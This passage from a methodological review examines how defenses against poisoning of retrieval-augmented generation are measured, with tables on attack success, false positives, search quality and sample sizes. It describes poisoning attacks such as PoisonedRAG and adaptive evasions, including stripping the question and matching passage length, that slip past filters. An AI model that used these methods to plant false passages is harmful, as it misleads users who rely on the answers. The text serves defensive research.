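The same two papers disagree about whether an attack raises or lowers these rates. Zhou and colleagues found that TrustRAG deleted fewer clean passages on Natural Questions when poison was present, about 8 percent with four poisoned passages per query. Cheng and colleagues found that the rate rose to 55.2 percent under PoisonedRAG, yet they report a "detection accuracy" of 94.1 percent for TrustRAG in that test. They define this measure as counting correct decisions on both clean and poisoned text, but in almost every row the figure equals 100 percent minus the miss rate, so it leaves out the clean passages that the filter wrongly deletes.

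RAGDefender's false-positive rate on attacked queries is an even poorer guide to its effect on ordinary search. As Kim, Lee and Koo describe the method for questions that need one passage, both groups contain at least one passage, so the estimated number of poisoned passages is never zero. For an unattacked query with five results, the filter must therefore delete at least one clean passage, a false-positive rate of at least 20 percent. In the ten-passage test, where every query had five poisoned passages that the filter could delete instead, the rate was only 5.2 percent. Deletions can also harm answers. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that defenses sometimes introduce the answer the attacker wanted.

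## Does less poison in the results mean fewer wrong answers?

Less poison in the results usually means fewer wrong answers, but not always. A language model that receives one poisoned passage among five may ignore it or repeat it, and a filter that removes the poison may also remove the passage with the right answer. A defense can therefore remove most of the poison and hardly change the answers. It can also prevent most of the false answers without removing any poison.

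### From poisoned passages to false answers

In their tests of TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of PoisonedRAG passages they added for each Natural Questions query. Each language model received the top five passages. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the attacker's answer with no defense.

| Language model | 1 passage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
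| Llama 3.1 8B | 73 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 51 | 62 | 79 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 49 | 60 | 69 | 80 |

Suppose a defense removes three of the five poisoned passages for every query. Going by these figures, GPT-4o's rate would fall from 80 to 49 percent, but Llama's would fall only from 98 to 93 percent. The poison hit rate would stay at 100 percent for both.

TrustRAG improves answers even when it doesn't remove the poison. Its filter misses nearly every poisoned passage that comes alone, yet the full system cut Llama's rate for one passage from 73 to 9 percent. It did so because its second stage draws on the model's own knowledge, and Llama could answer 70 percent of these questions correctly without retrieval. The second stage would probably help much less with a company's internal documents, which the model has never seen.

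The instructions in the prompt also matter. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) edited false statements into retrieved passages and told a small Llama model to answer only from the three passages it received. With one false passage, the model failed on 36 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and with three it failed on 72 percent. Many of these failures were refusals. With three false passages, the model declined to answer in 63 percent of runs and repeated the planted claim in only 15 percent.

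Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, instead told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted. GPT-4o knew the answers to 74 of the 100 questions without retrieval. It got 28 of those 74 wrong when it received three clean passages, 31 when one of the three was false, and 42 when all three were. One false passage therefore added only three errors to the 28 that occurred with clean passages. An automatic search picked the clean passages, and some may not have contained the answer, so good retrieval would probably do less harm. The two experiments used different questions, and Fasolino's had only 37 distinct ones, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference in results.

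A filter that removes a needed passage can do as much damage as the poison. When Fasolino gave the model three true but irrelevant passages, the model refused to answer in all 147 runs. It had answered correctly 84 percent of the time with no passages and a prompt that let it use its own knowledge.

Even if the relevant passage stays in the results, the other passages affect the answer. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six models one relevant Natural Questions passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were the kind that led the model to answer from them alone. nDCG and recall are the same in both cases. A defense that replaces poison with a misleading but unpoisoned passage can therefore score well on search quality and still lead to wrong answers.

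### Four answers to each query

Dahal and Xiong designed a test that follows individual queries through a defense. They collect four answers to each query: from the clean and the poisoned corpus, each with and without the defense. The query, the attacker's target answer and the language model stay the same. Three quantities describe what the defense changes:

prevented = share of queries that give the target answer under attack without the defense, but not with it

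introduced = share of queries that give the target answer under attack with the defense, but not without it

clean change = share giving the target answer on the clean corpus with the defense − the same share without it

The tests used 100 queries each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, along with PoisonedRAG passages. Llama 3 8B answered each query using Contriever's top five results. In the following row, TrustRAG defends HotpotQA against one poisoned passage per query, and an answer counts if it contains the target string.

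| Clean, no defense | Clean, TrustRAG | Poisoned, no defense | Poisoned, TrustRAG | Prevented | Introduced | Clean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | +12 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Dahal and Xiong argue that the attack success rate hides introduced answers. They are right if a report gives only the share of successful attacks that the defense stopped, here 20 of 60. A report that gives the rate before and after the defense includes the introduced answers, but it would show 60 both times, so readers couldn't see that 40 answers had changed.

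The clean change is also needed to interpret how many target answers poisoning adds. Poisoning adds 43 without TrustRAG (60 − 17) and 31 with it (60 − 29). The total under poisoning is 60 in both cases, so the attack looks weaker by 12 answers only because TrustRAG produced 12 more target answers on the clean corpus.

In these tests, the target also appeared in the answer more often when poison had pushed the evidence out of the results. With one poisoned passage and no defense, it appeared for 10 of the 21 HotpotQA queries that kept all their supporting passages (48 percent) and for 19 of the 22 that kept none (86 percent). The groups are small, and queries with no supporting passages may be harder anyway, but the difference is hard to dismiss, and the poison hit rate would not reflect it.

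### Mentioning a false answer or endorsing it

String matching counts any answer that contains the target, even one that rejects it. If the target is "no", it counts "I don't know", because "know" contains "no". Dahal and Xiong therefore had a second language model, GPT-4o mini, judge whether each answer endorsed the target.

The table gives both counts out of 100, string matches first and judged endorsements second. KeywordAgg, adapted from the RobustRAG defense, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines keywords from the answers. The last column shows results for a prompt that warns the model about unreliable evidence.

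| Collection and poisoned passages per query | No defense | TrustRAG | KeywordAgg | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 60 / 35 | 60 / 11 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 96 / 77 | 32 / 9 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | 64 / 42 | 46 / 7 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 |
| Natural Questions, 5 | 92 / 59 | 14 / 2 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 |

On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, TrustRAG looks useless when measured by string matching, but it cuts endorsements by more than two thirds. On Natural Questions with one poisoned passage, KeywordAgg has fewer string matches, but TrustRAG has far fewer endorsements. KeywordAgg's lead of four matches could easily be chance. TrustRAG's lead is less likely to be chance. It is 14.3 points on the 77 queries where the judge reached a decision about both defenses, with a 95 percent interval from 3.9 to 24.3. The warning made results worse on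 both collections with one poisoned passage.

Dahal and Xiong also read all 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string result. Of the 20 answers counted as prevented, 16 were real preventions. Only six of the 20 counted as introduced endorsed the target, while the other 14 mentioned it but questioned or rejected the poisoned evidence. The six still matter because the attack succeeded in those cases only when the defense was on.

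This review accounts for a net gain of ten answers, but the judge found 24 fewer endorsements. Most of the remaining gain probably comes from queries where both answers contained the target but only the undefended one endorsed it. TrustRAG tends to write long explanations (a median of about 170 words on a separate set of clean queries), which leaves room to mention a false answer.

The judge is also imperfect. With one poisoned passage, it was unsure about 10 of TrustRAG's answers on HotpotQA and 11 on Natural Questions. TrustRAG would keep its lead over KeywordAgg even if all of these were endorsements and none of KeywordAgg's uncertain answers were, but on Natural Questions the lead would shrink to 18 endorsements for TrustRAG against 20 for KeywordAgg.

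A blind human audit covered 100 answers, 95 of which had a target to check. The judge gave a definite verdict on 69 of those 95 and agreed with the human label on 64. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge may do better on ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues checked their own judge on systems without a defense and found agreement on 285 of 300 answers. Answers from defended systems may be harder to judge because they more often hedge or discuss conflicting claims.

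Changing the scoring method doesn't always change how defenses rank. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) rescored its results with a language-model judge, and the defenses kept their relative order. However, the judge also counted an attack as successful if the answer included the target, so it measured nearly the same thing as string matching. Some new papers, including *GuardRAG*, still measure attack success by string matching alone.

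Mistakes in saving answers can matter as much as the scoring rule. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of each final KeywordAgg answer. On HotpotQA, these truncated answers gave 23 string matches with one poisoned passage and 26 with five, while the full answers gave 60 and 91. The error made a defense with little or no effect by this measure look strong.

### Why a detector can fail when there is more poison

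Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer if the retrieval scores of the top five passages look unusual. They set each threshold so that about 1 percent of clean queries would trigger a refusal. One detector looks for a gap between the scores. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA query, it intercepted 59 of the 60 answers that contained the target, but with five poisoned passages it intercepted none of the 96.

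When there is one poisoned passage, its high score stands out from the clean passages' scores. With five, poisoned passages filled every top-five list, leaving no clean scores for comparison. On Natural Questions, detections fell from 32 of 64 to 1 of 92. The same drop occurred with a different language model. On HotpotQA, it also occurred after the researchers gave clean and poisoned passages the same length limit and switched to cosine similarity.

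This detector would seem nearly perfect on HotpotQA if judged only by the one-passage test. Even in that test, it replaces a false answer with a refusal, so a lower attack success rate doesn't mean that more users get the right answer.

It is also unclear whether TrustRAG preserves correct answers. Without a defense, the judge marked 87 of 200 answers to clean HotpotQA queries correct. With TrustRAG, it marked the answers to 20 of those 87 queries correct and five wrong, but gave no definite verdict on the other 62. The judge was also less reliable on correctness than on endorsement. Only 50 of its 68 definite verdicts on correctness agreed with people's.

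These results come from only 100 attacked queries per collection, and groups of ten queries shared the same injected passages. Dahal and Xiong adapted the defenses to a common setup, so the figures may not match those of the original systems. They tested TrustRAG and KeywordAgg with only one language model.

### ProGRank's retrieval and answer scores

Yin and colleagues also scored answers with both string matching and a judge when they tested ProGRank, the reranker that penalizes unstable passages. Without a defense, the attack success rate was higher with the judge than with string matching, by 3 points on HotpotQA, 8 on Natural Questions and 9 on MS MARCO. Dahal and Xiong found a lower rate with the judge than with string matching.

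Papers use different string-matching rules to count successful attacks. Yin and colleagues count an attack only if the answer contains the target and does not contain the correct answer. Such a rule can miss real successes. *PURPOSE* (2026), which presents another poisoning attack, describes a case where the correct answer, "midpiece", was part of the longer false one. The model gave the false answer, but string matching counted this as a successful defense because the response contained "midpiece".

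Averaged over three attacks, ProGRank was best or tied for best under both string matching and the judge, but the order of two rivals, GMTP and GRADA, depended on the method. On Natural Questions, GMTP let through fewer attacks than GRADA by string matching (1.3 against 2.8 percent) but more by the judge (9.3 against 5.5 percent). On HotpotQA, GRADA did better by string matching and GMTP did better by the judge. The differences are small, but a paper that used only one method could have presented either defense as the better one.

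ProGRank's attack success rate of zero was measured with only the top five passages in the prompt. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, about 30 percent of queries still had a poisoned passage in the top 50, but passages ranked below fifth never reach the prompt. The retrieval figures are also averages over many settings on a fifth of the queries, while the answer figures come from a chosen setting on the rest. Yin and colleagues rightly call their retrieval scores proxies.

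ProGRank stopped every attack, but many answers were still wrong. Under attack, only 38 to 45 percent of the answers with ProGRank contained the correct answer without the target, depending on the collection. Without a defense, 1 to 17 percent did.

### What a retrieval-only evaluation can support

The link between the two kinds of score fits in one equation:

A = h × a₁ + (1 − h) × a₀

A is the share of queries for which the model gives the attacker's answer, and h is the poison hit rate@k, where k is the number of passages in the prompt. That share is a₁ among queries whose prompt contains poison and a₀ among the rest. A retrieval test measures only h.

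Suppose a defense lowers h to 30 percent and leaves one poisoned passage in each affected prompt. If a₀ is zero and the figures from Zhou and colleagues apply, GPT-4o would give the attacker's answer to about 12 percent of queries and Llama to about 22 percent. A reader who doesn't know a₁ can conclude only that poison causes the false answer for at most 30 percent of queries.

This upper limit is useful because if h is zero at the k the system uses, the planted text never enters the prompt and cannot mislead any language model. For an ordinary search engine, where people read the results themselves, h directly measures how many searches show them poison.

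A hit rate above zero is a weaker basis for comparing defenses in a chatbot. A defense that leaves one poisoned passage in 40 percent of prompts could produce fewer false answers than one that leaves five in 30 percent. With GPT-4o, these defenses would give false answers to about 16 and 24 percent of prompts, respectively. Retrieval scores for poison also don't measure whether the remaining passages let the model answer correctly, so wrong answers could increase even if the hit rate falls to zero.

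## What would make two reported trade-offs comparable?

Suppose two papers test defenses on the same retriever, collection and poison. Without a defense, the poison hit rate@10 is 95 percent and clean nDCG@10 is 0.48. Defense A lowers these to 5 percent and 0.42, and defense B lowers them to 15 percent and 0.46. One defense is better outright only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one. Neither is here, because A keeps out more poison and B keeps more search quality.

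Most defenses have a threshold or a similar setting that makes them stricter or looser, and each of these papers has reported only one. The full results might look like this:

| Clean nDCG@10 | Hit rate, A | Hit rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 30% | 15% |
| 0.44 | 12% | 6% |
| 0.42 | 5% | 3% |

B lets through about half as much poison as A at every level of search quality, so B is the better defense. The two papers' results suggested a trade-off between A and B only because one paper reported the strictest setting and the other the loosest. Plotting each defense's hit rate against its clean nDCG at every setting gives a trade-off curve. If two curves cross, the better defense depends on how much search quality the operator will give up.

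Pathmanathan and colleagues ran RAGPart and RAGMask at more than a dozen settings each on FiQA, enough to plot a rough curve for each defense. The table gives the highest clean success rate each defense reached while keeping AdvRAGgen's hit rate within a limit.

| Highest hit rate allowed | Best success rate, RAGPart | Best success rate, RAGMask |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | Not reached |
| 5% | 41% | 65% |
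| 7% | 60% | 66% |
| 10% | 60% | 71% |
| 20% | 60% | 73% |

RAGMask does better than RAGPart at every hit-rate limit it can meet. Only RAGPart got the hit rate down to 1 percent, but it then lost almost half of the 74 percent of searches that succeed without a defense. RAGMask's lead may be too large, because its runs seem to have started with weaker poison. Both curves also somewhat overstate performance, because the best of many settings was picked using the same queries that score them, so some of the apparent benefit is due to chance. RAGMask also slows search because it has to run the encoder many extra times for each query.

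### Matching the clean loss

Two defenses can be compared without a full curve if both reduce search quality by the same amount. The experimenter chooses a loss, such as 0.01 nDCG, and adjusts each defense on a set of clean queries until search quality falls by that much. The experimenter then measures how much poison each defense lets through on a separate set of queries. This avoids deciding how much search quality a given reduction in poison is worth.

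For filters, researchers can match the false-positive rate instead. Kumar and Sahaym did this at 5 percent. These are their results for PoisonedRAG's original Natural Questions passages, with the question included:

| Filter | Miss rate, own threshold | False-positive rate, own threshold | Miss rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100.0% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| DRS | 85.4% | 15.4% | 97.0% |
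| Cheng's RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's classifier | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

DRS catches more poisoned passages than the perplexity filter when each runs at its own threshold, but only because it also deletes about 30 times as many clean passages. When both are set to the same false-positive rate, the perplexity filter catches more.

TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender keep or delete each passage without producing a score, so they have no threshold to adjust to reach a 5 percent false-positive rate. The experimenter can instead adjust the other filters to match the rate of either one. In this test, TrustRAG's false-positive rate was 14.9 percent, which happens to be almost the same as that of DRS, and TrustRAG missed none of the poison.

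The measured false-positive rate is a better basis for comparison than the intended one, which can be far off. Kumar and Sahaym set both DRS and the perplexity filter to delete 1 percent of clean passages, but across four corpora DRS deleted 10.3 percent and the perplexity filter deleted 0.3 percent. The perplexity threshold was the 99th percentile of scores from at most 200 clean passages, which made it the second-highest score in the sample.

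Equal false-positive rates also don't guarantee equal losses in search quality, as GMTP's results on MS MARCO showed. When a collection has relevance labels, it is better to match the loss in nDCG.

### How many queries are enough?

A test in which no attack succeeds doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

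(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

Yin and colleagues report a judged attack success rate of zero for ProGRank, using 80 queries per collection. They averaged over three retrievers and three language models, but repeating the same 80 queries nine times is much less informative than using 720 different ones. To bring the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate below 1 percent, they would have needed 299 queries with no successful attack.

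For search quality, the useful quantity is the change in each query's nDCG when the defense is switched on. If these changes have a standard deviation of s, the 95 percent margin of error for their average is

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

The table uses a standard deviation of 0.2, which is plausible. A defense would produce about that much if it removed the only relevant passage from first place for 4 percent of queries and did not change the results for the others.

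| Test queries | Margin for the change in nDCG | Highest attack rate still possible after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.4 points | 3.7% |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 3.0% |
| 648 (all of FiQA) | 1.5 points | 0.5% |
| 1,540 | 1.0 point | 0.2% |
| 3,452 (all of Natural Questions) | 0.7 points | 0.09% |
| 6,980 (all of MS MARCO) | 0.5 points | 0.04% |

With 100 queries, a real loss of three points could easily look like no loss or a loss of six. Small samples are understandable for attacks, since someone has to make the poison and pay for a language model to answer. Measuring clean nDCG requires neither step, and the queries and labels already exist. A paper that measures clean search on 100 Natural Questions queries therefore has no good reason to discard the other 97 percent of the available queries, unless the defense is very slow.

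Published measures of spread can also be hard to interpret. Yin and colleagues print a ± figure beside each result without explaining it. One of ProGRank's accuracy scores is 0.300 ± 0.483, which is exactly the standard deviation of three correct answers out of ten. GRADA's attack success rate of 0.080 ± 0.273 fits eight successes out of 100. The two defenses may therefore have been tested on different numbers of queries. If ProGRank's attack success rates of zero came from only ten queries, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. Another ProGRank entry, 0.032 ± 0.316, is impossible for yes-or-no outcomes, whose standard deviation at that average can't exceed about 0.18. The ± figures therefore don't help readers judge how precise the results are.

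### Paired tests and "no significant loss"

The margins above assume that the experimenter runs the same queries with and without the defense and subtracts the scores query by query. This pairing keeps differences in query difficulty from adding noise to the comparison. If nDCG has a standard deviation of 0.4 across queries, comparing two separate groups of queries would take about 12,300 queries in each group for a margin of one point, instead of 1,540 in a paired test.

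For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the queries whose outcome changed. If the defense makes no difference, each of these queries is equally likely to have changed in either direction. In Dahal and Xiong's test of TrustRAG, 20 target answers disappeared and 20 new ones appeared, so the p-value is 1. The 95 percent interval for the net reduction runs from −12 to +13 queries out of 100. The result is therefore compatible with TrustRAG adding or preventing about a dozen target answers, and does not show that the defense had no effect on that count.

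Too few queries can also make a loss in search quality look like no loss. If a defense lowers nDCG by an average of 1.5 points on 100 queries, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 2.4. The loss is not statistically significant, but a loss of five points is still possible. With all 3,452 Natural Questions queries, the same average loss would have an interval of 0.8 to 2.2 points and would be statistically significant.

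To support a claim that a defense does no meaningful harm, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate. If the limit is one point, the whole confidence interval for the loss has to be below one point. A measured loss of 0.2 points on all of Natural Questions would pass, because the interval would end at a loss of 0.9.

The calculation also has to account for groups of related results. Dahal and Xiong injected the same set of passages for each group of ten queries, so they resampled whole groups to compute their intervals. Kumar and Sahaym ran each of 40 questions with five random seeds, but the retrieved candidates hardly changed between seeds. The 200 results therefore contained little more information than 40 would, so they treated the five runs of each question as one unit.

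### How often do attacks happen?

The choice of defense depends on the attack rate, even with a precise pair of curves. By the break-even formula used for GMTP, a defense that lowers quality by 0.02 on ordinary queries and raises it by 0.40 on attacked ones breaks even when attackers target 0.02 / 0.42, or 4.8 percent, of queries. Average quality falls by 0.016 if they target 1 percent of queries and rises by 0.022 if they target 10 percent.

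The attack rate can also determine which of two defenses, if either, an operator should use, even when the published results are the same. Suppose a lighter defense loses 0.01 on clean queries and gains 0.30 on attacked ones, while the stronger defense loses a further 0.01 and gains a further 0.10. Below an attack rate of 3.2 percent, the operator would do best with neither. Between 3.2 and 9.1 percent, the lighter defense is best, and above 9.1 percent, the stronger one is.

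If quality lost to an attack matters ten times as much as quality lost on an ordinary search, the first defense breaks even at 0.5 rather than 4.8 percent.

Kumar and Sahaym build unequal harms into the filter's threshold. Let ρ be the harm of letting one poisoned passage through divided by the harm of deleting one clean passage. The filter should then delete a passage when

probability that the passage is poisoned ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

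If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If missing poison is 20 times as bad, it falls to 4.8 percent. On lengthened legal poison, this rule cut total harm per 1,000 queries from 4,195 units with a fixed 50 percent threshold to 2,585. But in 12 of 26 tests it changed no decisions, so those tests can't show which threshold is better. In five of them, ρ was 1, so the two thresholds were identical. In others, the poison was so easy to recognize that nearly every score was close to 0 or 1. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which a filter trained on one mix of poisoned and clean passages may not give on another.

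### What shared test setups fix and what they change

Running every defense in the same setup removes many of these differences. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues tests every defense against the same attacks on the same 100 questions, with the same retriever, number of passages, language model and judge. Each broad type of attack has its own set of questions, so results are more comparable within a type than between types.

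The benchmark also includes an unintended test of clean performance, because an attack called Phantom failed to get its passages into the top five on Natural Questions, leaving essentially no poison in the prompts. In that test, the system answered 99 percent of the questions correctly without a defense, 82 percent with TrustRAG, and 95 percent with AstuteRAG, which merges the retrieved text with the language model's own knowledge. Against black-box PoisonedRAG, TrustRAG lowered the attack success rate from 62 to 5 percent, while AstuteRAG lowered it only to 58 percent. Neither defense is better on both measures, and because both faced the same tests, the difference between them is unlikely to come from the setup.

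A shared setup also differs from those in the original papers. Phantom, for example, failed because the benchmark uses cosine similarity instead of dot products. Results also depend on which model writes the poison. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write PoisonedRAG's passages instead of GPT-4o-mini, the black-box attack's success rate rose from 62 to 84 percent, with GPT-4o-mini answering the questions in both cases. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the writer partly because of its estimated cost, $10 for Natural Questions compared with $96 for GPT-4.1. The benchmark therefore tested every defense against a weaker version of PoisonedRAG than an attacker with a modest budget could produce.

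The benchmark reports averages over five runs and omits the variance because it was small. Repeated runs on the same 100 questions don't measure how much the result would change with other questions. For a success rate of 62 percent, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is about ±9.5 points.

Yin and colleagues describe tuning ProGRank but not the methods they compare it with. Their version of PoisonedRAG optimizes its passages for dot products, while ProGRank ranks by cosine similarity. Without a defense, the attack still succeeded for most queries, but a version built for cosine similarity might have been harder to stop.

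A shared setup is more convincing if its designers first reproduce each defense's published result under the original conditions and then change one condition at a time. They should also tune every defense with the same number of queries and candidate settings. Otherwise, a defense may score low only because it was poorly tuned or reimplemented incorrectly.

### A minimum report

Readers could compare most defenses without a shared setup if each paper reported the following:

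- nDCG@10 and recall@k on the full clean corpus, with and without the defense, for all test queries.
- The poison hit rate at several values of k and for at least two attack budgets.
- The number of poisoned passages per query and in total, along with the corpus size, which gives the poison share.
- How the researchers made the poison, including whether it contains the question and how its length compares with that of clean passages.
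- Results at several settings of the defense.
- An attack adapted to the defense.
- 95 percent intervals for the paired differences.

An attack adapted to evade a defense counts only if the changed passage is still retrieved and still makes its false claim. Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from their poisoned medical passages and matched the passages' length to that of ordinary documents. Their classifier then missed every poisoned passage that was retrieved, but only 18 percent were retrieved, so the miss rate alone greatly overstates the attack's strength.

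Testing a defense against combined attacks is also useful. *ShieldRAG* (2026) presents a defense tested on Natural Questions. When it faced one of three attacks alone, the attacker's answer appeared for at most 2 percent of queries, and 85 to 87 percent of answers were correct. When the corpus contained poison from a mix of attacks, the attacker's answer appeared for 5 percent of queries, and accuracy fell to 77 percent.

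The next table compares three defense papers against the main items. The entries for Cheng's RAGuard come partly from Kumar and Sahaym's survey of published evaluations.

| Item | RAGPart and RAGMask | ProGRank | Cheng's RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean search on the full corpus | Success rate only | None; pools of 50 clean passages | No nDCG or recall |
| Poison in the results | Hit rate for one unstated list length | Hit rate for k from 5 to 50 | Miss rate and false-positive rate |
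| How the poison was made | Described, with some settings missing | Detailed attack settings | Unclear whether it contains the question |
| Several settings of the defense | Yes, for both measures on FiQA | Yes, for poison | Clean answers at three false-positive rates |
| Adapted attack | None | Yes | Two |
| Test queries | Not stated | 80 per collection | 100 per collection |

None of the three meets the minimum, and each lacks something different. Pathmanathan and colleagues come closest on the trade-off because they search full corpora and vary the settings, but they give no intervals. They mention 512 randomly chosen queries but call them a training set. ProGRank reports the most informative poison scores of the three and also tests an adapted attack. That attack raised the judged attack success rate from zero to between 1.6 and 3.4 percent, but with 80 queries the increase could be chance.

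Some of these gaps would take little work to fill. Pathmanathan and colleagues could compute nDCG from the result lists they already have, and Cheng and colleagues could do the same with the passages their filter keeps. ProGRank needs a new experiment on the full corpus. At nearly five seconds per query, running all 3,452 Natural Questions queries would take about five hours for one retriever at one setting.
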